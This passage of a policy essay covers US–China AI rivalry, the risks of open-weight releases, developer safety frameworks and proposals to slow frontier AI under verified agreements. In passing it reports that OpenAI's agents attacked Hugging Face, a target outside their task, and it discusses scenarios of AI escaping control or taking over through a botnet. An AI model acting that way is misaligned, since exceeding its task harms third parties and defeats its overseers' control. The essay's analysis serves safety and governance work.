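The U.S. government had not chosen a clear policy by December. Officials had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have blocked American companies from using their technology without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options, such as procurement rules and security warnings. David Sacks publicly supported open weights, but in August the White House left them off a list of 15 critical technologies, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

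Congress had narrower plans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, introduced on 1 October, that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or models that others had derived from them by retraining or distillation. Neither bill was law in mid-October, but an American firm that sells to the government would still have reason to avoid Chinese weights in case they became illegal later. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

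The US government has so far treated American open-weight models more leniently than closed ones. In August the White House showed leading companies a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt. The scheme covers closed models with the strongest hacking skills, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, says open ones might face review later if their abilities jump. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out that the government had not published the rules by October.

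This exemption is odd, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall open weights. The best defence is that American open-weight models have been weaker than the closed ones. That defence would fail as soon as an American open-weight model led the field, and a review after that model's release would come too late.

### The Chinese case

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026, days after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. The company presented openness as its answer to restriction, offering a strong model that no government could take away from customers. The US order made the open release look like a matter of principle, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai released the model openly, because the company had been doing so with its main models since 2025.

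GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos only at spotting flaws and was far worse at exploiting them, so Itdaily's *'Open Chinese AI model rivals Mythos in cybersecurity'* goes too far in treating its release as evidence that American restrictions had a weak basis. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said the company would probably have an open rival to Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that an open world needed an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. According to Axios, Z.ai claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. If the findings are real, they benefit everyone, including Americans. But Z.ai could have provided the scans without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did.

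Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send their data to a server in China but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of customers can let them supply the computers, and the free model advertises the developer's paid products. For the Chinese government, a popular open model weakens American control over who gets AI and makes China look generous, at little expense to the state.

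These reasons apply best to a company that is behind. Once a company has the model that customers want most, publishing it lets other firms sell access for less, because they didn't pay to train it. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open Qwen models, kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, and ByteDance has kept its leading models closed too. Z.ai and Moonshot still publish the weights of their best-known models, but only after a delay or after weakening some of the models' skills. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open models partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

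Countries that rely on Chinese open models may therefore depend on China staying behind. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, but a developer that took the lead might not release its next model openly. The same applies to anyone who relies on Meta's open models.

### "They have it anyway"

Defenders of a release often claim that it adds little risk because rivals or criminals already have something equivalent. To test this claim, we need to estimate the marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The method is to assess how much harm people could already do with existing tools, how well existing defences work, and what the new model changes.

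The claim is right when people can already download a model that is just as good at the dangerous task, but wrong when the release would be the first such model or would end a delay that defenders were using.

Suppose an American developer has a model whose hacking skills no open-weight model can match, and a Chinese developer will publish an equal one in five months. Defenders are meanwhile using closed models to repair their software. If criminals got such a model now, they would do $100 million of damage in the first month. Each month of repairs reduces this by $10 million until it levels off at $20 million. (The numbers are invented.)

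If the American developer publishes immediately, the release causes 100 + 90 + 80 + 70 + 60 = $400 million in damage before the Chinese model arrives. From the sixth month, criminals have an equal model either way, so the later damage does not count against the release.

| When an equal open-weight model would appear anyway | Marginal damage from releasing now |
|---|---|
| Already available | $0 |
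| In 1 month | $100 million |
| In 5 months | $400 million |
| In 10 months | $560 million |
| Never | $560 million in the first 10 months, then $20 million a month |

Most of the damage occurs in the early months, so even a short delay can prevent much of it. If the American developer in the example waited three months before publishing, the marginal damage would fall from $400 million to $130 million. Releasing immediately would still be worthwhile if open access saved defenders and other users more than $80 million a month over the five months.

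AISI considered GLM-5.2 the best open-weight model at hacking when it tested the model, so nobody could say that an equally capable one was already available. But Moonshot planned to publish the stronger Kimi K3 at the end of July. If Moonshot would have done so whether or not GLM-5.2 was released, GLM-5.2 made these hacking skills openly available about six weeks earlier. Muse Spark Open probably added less hacking risk when it appeared in October, because K3 and GLM-5.3 were already available.

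Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to measure how much the model could add to what attackers can already do. Its researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but the researchers did not think it advanced the frontier much. This test is better evidence than a general benchmark because an attacker can retrain the weights too.

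Comparing models by overall ability can miss the danger, because two models may have the same average score while only one gives useful help with a virus. The added danger also depends on who already has the capability. If China's intelligence service already has it, publishing it may add little to the danger from China but a great deal to the danger from criminals.

A developer's decision to release a model openly can also change its rivals' plans. A Chinese company might publish its weights sooner because an American one did, or build its next model from the American weights.

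### Whether openness helps defenders

The July letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many people examining an open model will find and fix its weaknesses. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports the first claim. The second relies on a comparison with open-source software, which, according to the letter, supports most of the internet. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a program and send everyone the new version, but if a developer publishes a safer version of a model, an attacker will keep using the old one.

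Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders in every field. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. A bank can install a software patch overnight, much faster than a country can vaccinate its population. The case for open weights is therefore stronger for models with hacking skills than for models with biological skills, and a developer might reasonably publish the former and withhold the latter.

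There is already some evidence of misuse. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though this does not show that the attack would have failed without them. Axios also reports a Halcyon security analyst's view that criminals who used to buy malicious AI tools could now build their own by downloading GLM-5.2.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

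The industry letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. Someone may also find a dangerous use a year after release, with better tools or more computing power, so tests before release show only what the model can do with the methods known at the time.

Because an open release cannot be undone, a developer has a reason to wait even when a model looks safe, provided it can learn more about the risk in the meantime. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure that its model is harmless, that publishing it would bring benefits of $10 million a month, and that a harmful model would do $2 billion of damage. Publishing now has an expected loss of $100 million. If three months of testing would reveal every harmful model, waiting would forgo $30 million of benefits but avoid that loss. If testing would catch only a quarter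 of harmful models, waiting would avoid just $25 million of expected loss, which is less than the benefits forgone.

Rivalry discourages this kind of patience in both developers and governments. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the law can do little by the time a government acts, because once a developer has published the weights, export controls help only if they apply at the right points. American export rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain, so a developer could find it easier to give a model to the whole world than to sell it to one Chinese company.

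Some precautions can hold up better than refusals after a developer publishes a model's weights. For example, the developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model in separate modules, which could make open models safer.

### Sharing safety work with a rival

The reason for openness about safety is different. An accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans, so the United States benefits if Chinese developers control their systems well. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use. American officials described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. The locks would make Soviet bombs less likely to go off by mistake without making them more powerful.

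AI safety methods can also make models more capable. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also turned awkward text predictors into products like ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. An army would also value a reliable system and, as the work of Stafford and colleagues suggests, might deploy it sooner.

The effect of sharing therefore depends on what a developer shares. The design of a filter that blocks requests about weapons would help a rival prevent misuse but do little to improve the rival's general capabilities. A better way to make agents follow long instructions would make the rival's models both safer and more capable. Tests fall between these two cases. A Chinese laboratory could use an American test for deception to check its own model, but it could also train the model to pass the test.

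Incident reports can reveal capabilities by accident. Anyone who read about the break-in at Hugging Face learned what OpenAI's agents could do. They also learned that test environments had to be better isolated, which every laboratory running similar tests urgently needed to know. A developer can often explain how its controls failed while withholding the details of the attack until the affected companies have repaired their systems. Reporting would still be embarrassing, and a company in a race may worry more about its reputation than about what its rival learns.

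In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness was mostly good for society in the short term, because more people could use new technology and improve it. But he worried that if everyone publishes their code and research, several developers are likely to be close together when advanced AI arrives. With a lead of a month instead of a year, a developer could not spend six months on safety and still finish first.

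Openness about code and science therefore makes it harder for a careful leader to slow down. Openness about capabilities might do the same by showing followers that they are close. Bostrom was more favourable to sharing safety techniques, because they reduce the danger whoever wins, and to openness about goals, which can reassure outsiders about what the winner would do. He also saw an advantage in a closer contest, because one developer would be less likely to gain power over everyone else. That advantage matters more to people who fear a monopoly more than an accident.

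### Opening the research on both sides

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes far more openness than Bostrom recommended. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China publish nearly everything about how they train frontier models (summarised in 80000_Hours, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Developers would reveal their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and other parties could see what their research data centres were doing. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, so nobody would read users' conversations.

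Kokotajlo expects this to let safety researchers everywhere work on the real systems. Outsiders could spot dangerous practices, or values that a company had secretly built into its models, and each government could see whether the other was keeping its promises. Less advanced companies and countries would also catch up, which he counts as a benefit because he fears that a few people will control the strongest AI.

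This is the closely matched contest that worried Bostrom. Plan A is meant to make it safe by banning the rapid self-improvement that would turn a small lead into a decisive one. Without that ban, full transparency would give every developer its rivals' latest ideas, and each would fear that another would use them first. The transparency and the ban depend on each other, so a government that adopted only the transparency could make the race worse.

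One side could read the other's research and conceal some of its own. Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could cover about 99 percent of the relevant computing power, because it sits in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimates that the initial equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion. He argues that a secret project with smuggled chips would be too small to keep pace with the open ones.

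That answer is plausible as long as computing power decides who is ahead. It is weaker if a small team can combine published research with one important discovery of its own, and a secret project would not obey the limit on self-improvement. If the deal collapsed, the plan provides for the destruction of new data centres, but neither country could take back the research it had shared.

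## How rivalry enters decisions to slow down

Plan A needs two governments to agree, but AI companies have to decide how fast to move while there is no agreement. Several of them account for their competitors in the rules they set for themselves.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

A frontier developer's safety policy names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier. A model with Critical capability could create entirely new ways of causing harm and needs safeguards even during development.

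OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has an exception, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

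The reasonable case for such a clause is that if attackers can download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, strict limits on a closed model may mostly get in the way of honest users. But OpenAI would make all these judgements itself, at a time when it might be losing customers to that rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could gradually lower the standards of all the others.

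OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause, since it promised to announce any adjustment and no such announcement is known. The framework was still in force on 1 September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming.

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra, its next model, and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with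 the release.

Anthropic's original policy was stricter about stopping even if its competitors did not. In 2023 the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this pledge and similar ones by Meta and OpenAI in an August 2026 letter demanding that all three companies stop developing AI. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the letter.

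By then Anthropic had dropped the pledge. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still committed to delaying dangerous models while it had a significant lead. If every developer had this rule, only the leader would have to wait, and only until another developer caught up.

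Google DeepMind made a looser commitment. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. A company that can always point to a competitor without such safeguards could easily use this condition to justify not adopting them, though Google DeepMind is not known to have done so.

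### Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development when necessary. They wrote that each company and each country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development. Dean Ball, who signed the statement, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than that of summer 2026.

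Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought, developers could learn a great deal from the models they had. He argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

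His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
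3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second may break antitrust law, because it involves competitors agreeing to hold back their products. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested using the Defense Production Act, a US law that can shield companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on a government-approved plan.

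Amodei still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he tries to reconcile this with slowing down in three ways. First, he argues that pacing is slower than racing but does not stop progress, and that if all the leading American companies do it together, none of them falls behind the others. Second, he argues that the United States has a large enough lead to allow some caution. Third, he argues that it can slow China by other means. In his November essay, he wants Washington to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as measures that Amodei supports.

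Under the plan, the United States would therefore seek China's cooperation on safety while trying to keep it behind in AI. That is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while denying each other technology. But a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a slowdown proposed by the leading country, alongside tighter chip controls, was meant to make its lead permanent.

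The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the September essay by the evening it was published, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had argued the opposite two days earlier. Neither the US government nor the Chinese government joined them in endorsing the essay.

Agreeing was easy while no company had to act, so the first step is a better test of whether the companies meant it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would study its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on publishing findings, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. OpenAI's announcement is some evidence that one company's example can influence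 another, though the White House had recommended the same thing in the meantime.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving models' capabilities to safety projects.

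Extra time helps only if enough people use it to make AI safer. In August, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. If he was right, a pause at OpenAI would have improved safety very little unless the company had also assigned more people to this work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most outside measurements of the lead fall below the upper half of that range.

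The AI Futures Project reached a much smaller figure. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments, and the large training run can use what they have learned when it starts in January.

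A delay might lose Anthropic roughly six weeks of its commercial lead on its next model, but it would postpone dangerous AI by only two to three days. A company can thus give up a lot to gain everyone else little time, although six weeks spent on securing the weights could still prevent a theft.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

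Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Length of wait | AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
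| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Each model helps to build the next, so a wait at every generation can delay progress by more than the length of a single wait. The effect is limited because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, during each wait. Both sets of estimates rest on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement does not confirm that the model is right. They also assume the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Even so, 126 days is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger.

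### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to be careful. How much of the lead it loses depends on the follower's progress in the meantime. Suppose the leader waits *d* months, and this delays the follower by a fraction *f* of that time because the follower depends on the leader's work. The lead then shrinks by *d* × (1 − *f*) months. With a lead of six months, a wait of two months and *f* = 0.5, the lead shrinks by one month, to five.

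If the follower is completely independent, *f* is 0 and the leader loses a month of its lead for every month it waits. If the follower can only copy, *f* is 1 and waiting costs nothing. The table gives the lead that remains out of an original six months:

| Leader waits | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | none | 3 months | 4.5 months |
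| 12 months | follower leads by 6 months | none | 3 months |
| 24 months | follower leads by 18 months | follower leads by 6 months | none |

Here *d* has to mean a delay in the capability itself. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's six-week delay counts as a two-to-three-day delay in capability, so it would shorten the American lead by three days at most. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI or Google moved ahead in the meantime, because the lead is measured from the country's best developer.

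The best available estimate of *f* comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. If the lead is six months, Chinese developers would need 12 months to make six months of progress, which is half their usual speed, so *f* would be 0.5. By the same calculation, *f* is about 0.67 for a lead of four months and 0.33 for a lead of eight.

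Nobody has measured how fast China would advance without American models to learn from, and the group that made this forecast favours slowing down. Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed, because major Chinese releases paused after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation but resumed with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

When an American company delays a training run, Chinese developers are not slowed immediately, because they can still distil the models it has already released. They lose time later, when the next American model does not appear on schedule. The longer the leader waits, the less is left to copy, so *f* probably rises during a long slowdown. The value of *f* would be lower if American companies already kept their best models to themselves, because rivals could not distil those models whether or not they were delayed.

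*f* could also be negative. If an American slowdown persuaded Beijing to pool the country's chips and try to overtake, Chinese developers would speed up. At *f* = −0.5, a two-month wait would shrink the lead by three months. China has much less computing power than the United States, which limits how much its developers could speed up, but the possibility matters more in a long slowdown that gives the government time to reorganise.

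The formula makes it easier to judge Amodei's hope for an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, the United States could slow down by a year on its own only if *f* were at least 0.5, and by two years only if *f* were at least 0.75. At those minimum values, the slowdown would use up the entire lead. With a 12-month lead, the top of Amodei's range, *f* = 0.5 would be enough for two years. A domestic slowdown might therefore last about a year on plausible assumptions, but anything much longer needs China's agreement.

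### Theft and timing

A lead also shrinks if the follower steals the leader's model. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure enough to keep out a determined government. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, but Chinese spies copy each new model a month after an American company trains it. The lead in dangerous capabilities is then only one month. If American companies waited three months and used the time to make theft impossible, at *f* = 0.5 the six-month lead would fall to 4.5 months, but the lead in dangerous capabilities would rise from one month to 4.5.

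This argument is a good reply to people who think any delay helps China, and it fits Anthropic's stated reason for waiting until January. But the argument depends on companies becoming secure in that time. If spies still got in after the delay, the United States would have lost part of its lead without gaining any protection.

The leader also has to choose when to use its lead. Slowing down is probably more valuable later, when researchers will have more capable AI to study and to help with safety work. That is a reason to hurry now and slow down just before AI can automate its own development. But the forecasters worry that a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or that developers may pass the dangerous point before officials agree that they have reached it. Members of the group disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good now, but they all want a trial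 of moderate measures so that companies and inspectors learn how to pace development.

### How much safety rules slow a country down

Some safety measures use up little of the lead. Scott Alexander estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would set the United States back by about 1 to 2 percent. If that means progress is 1 to 2 percent slower, the country would lose roughly four to seven days of its lead each year, even if the follower's progress were completely independent of its own. Politicians who oppose such rules because of China are therefore objecting to a loss that is small compared with a lead of several months.

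Alexander's figure would not apply to the strongest measures under discussion. OpenAI's monitoring alone had an overhead of about 20 percent. The AI Futures Project suggests that a law could require frontier companies to spend 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would still earn money, but their progress would slow dramatically. Ordinary safety rules would burden companies far less, so the burden of one kind of measure should not be used to argue for or against the other.

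The same forecasters propose publishing nearly all the safety research done under such a law. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to improve its models would have to share the results with competitors, so it would gain little by cheating. Chinese developers could also read the published work, which would reduce *f*. The forecasters would therefore let companies withhold details that reveal a model's design, and they do not want the United States to publish all its AI research unless China does the same.

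### Critics of the plan

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. This is a weak criticism of what Anthropic has actually done. A delay of a few days helps China very little, and better protection of model weights makes them harder for Chinese intelligence to steal.

The criticism is stronger against the legislation Amodei wants, because Chinese developers would not have to obey it. The legislation would block companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities unless safety had improved too. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That would require American officials to notice in time, and they would have little warning if the Chinese state kept a capable model secret. A law could partly deal with this by requiring regular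 reviews of the evidence on China and allowing officials to relax the limits quickly.

Others object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but does not think an AI company should police itself or its industry. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down, and an equal slowdown for all companies would keep it ahead.

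Self-interest cannot explain all of Anthropic's behaviour, because the delay in November applied to Anthropic alone. But Karpf's main point doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. A company can break a promise to itself when keeping it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its 2023 pledge. Amodei accepts much of this, since he is asking for a law. OpenAI also argues that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory or company. Neither position settles what companies should do before there is a law. If they wait for one, they keep racing in the meantime, and their lobbyists can help block it.

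People who are more worried about AI think the plan is far too timid. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85.

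Lifland also wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. He expects that learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any lead the United States could realistically have.

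Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that one or two more years would make a great difference, careful use of a lead might be nearly enough. If Lifland is right, even a perfectly managed American slowdown would leave most of the work undone. In an example with illustrative numbers, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over if companies go at full speed, and about 40 percent if the United States paces itself as well as it can while staying ahead of China. Someone with such beliefs would consider a domestic slowdown useful but unacceptable as a final plan.

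The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that companies need to wait for an agreement. He thinks that by August the situation had become so dangerous that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be trying to make models more capable. He argues that the danger makes stopping sensible for each company, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and that when one stops, it becomes easier for others to follow. He acknowledges that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached that level, though he had become less confident of this.

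Another objection is that rivalry with China is a poor explanation for the companies' behaviour. Hammond describes them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and only "to a lesser extent" with China. If so, an agreement among a handful of American companies could remove most of the pressure to hurry, and China would become the main obstacle only after that.

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he also fears what China would do with it, which assumes that the Chinese government could control it. Both fears can be justified if they concern different systems. Users can control a model like Mythos Preview well enough for it to be a useful weapon, while nobody might be able to control a much more capable one. But then a lead is valuable only for the first kind of system. Reaching the second kind before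 China would mean losing control before China does, so rivalry would no longer be a reason to hurry once developers get close to it.

### What the governments have agreed

The US government has taken up parts of Amodei's first and third steps. In September 2026 it issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended that AI companies work with embedded evaluators or take similar measures. The accord can encourage willing companies, but as a recommendation it gives evaluators no power over a company that refuses them access or ignores their findings.

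During a Chinese state visit the same month, the two governments agreed to create a hotline for reporting AI incidents, alongside their formal dialogue on AI. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could use the line to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, and it works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

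Neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump's remarks in Ireland left little room for wider cooperation on safety. He seems willing to exchange warnings about accidents but not to accept limits on the pace of American development. That position is coherent if accidents are the only shared danger. If the speed of development is also a danger, a hotline would let the governments report the consequences but not prevent them.

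IFP, a Washington technology policy think tank, recommends that the two countries use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to develop ways of checking compliance. These steps would not commit Trump or any later president to a slowdown, but they would make one possible much sooner if an accident changed their minds.

### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors can check some limits much more easily than others. The AI Futures Project suggests four kinds:

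| Limit | What inspectors need to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A complete pause on frontier training | Whether chips are only running existing models for customers | Companies can store up data and ideas for later |
| A cap on computing power for research | How each company divides its computing power | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
| No use of recent models for AI research | Which model did which work | Inspectors must be able to see what each model is doing |
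| A maximum level of risk | How likely the company is to cause a catastrophe | Experts disagree, and companies will press for low estimates |

In the United States, auditors with broad access to a company could enforce most of these limits. They could read its records, interview staff and protect anyone who reported cheating. The government could choose the auditors and prosecute companies that lied to them.

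An agreement with China would need stronger evidence because a government, unlike a company, could tamper with equipment, order staff to keep quiet or hide a data centre inside a military base. The forecasters therefore want devices that monitor the network connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running one for customers needs far fewer chips working together. Inspectors could use this difference to detect forbidden training without reading users' messages. Engineers might also alter data centres so that they could run models but not train them.

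None of this would help with chips the inspectors did not know about. A small hidden stock might not matter while everyone else was moving at normal speed, but during a long pause even a slow secret project could get ahead. Both governments would therefore need records of where chips went after they left the factory, and China would have to reveal any it had smuggled in. It might hesitate to do so while the United States was still prosecuting smugglers.

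While an agreement to slow down held, factories would go on making chips, and the two countries would accumulate far more computing power than it let them use for training. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of that power to AI research at once and advance faster than before the slowdown. An agreement that failed after two years could be worse than none, unless it also limited the supply of chips or arranged for countries to lose access to them.

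Building and testing the necessary equipment will take time, and the two governments would have to agree on inspectors they both trusted. The United States could start by asking its own companies to set aside 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for safety research and letting auditors check that they did. It would learn which checks worked without revealing anything to China. It would lose some of its lead, but it could measure and reverse that loss.
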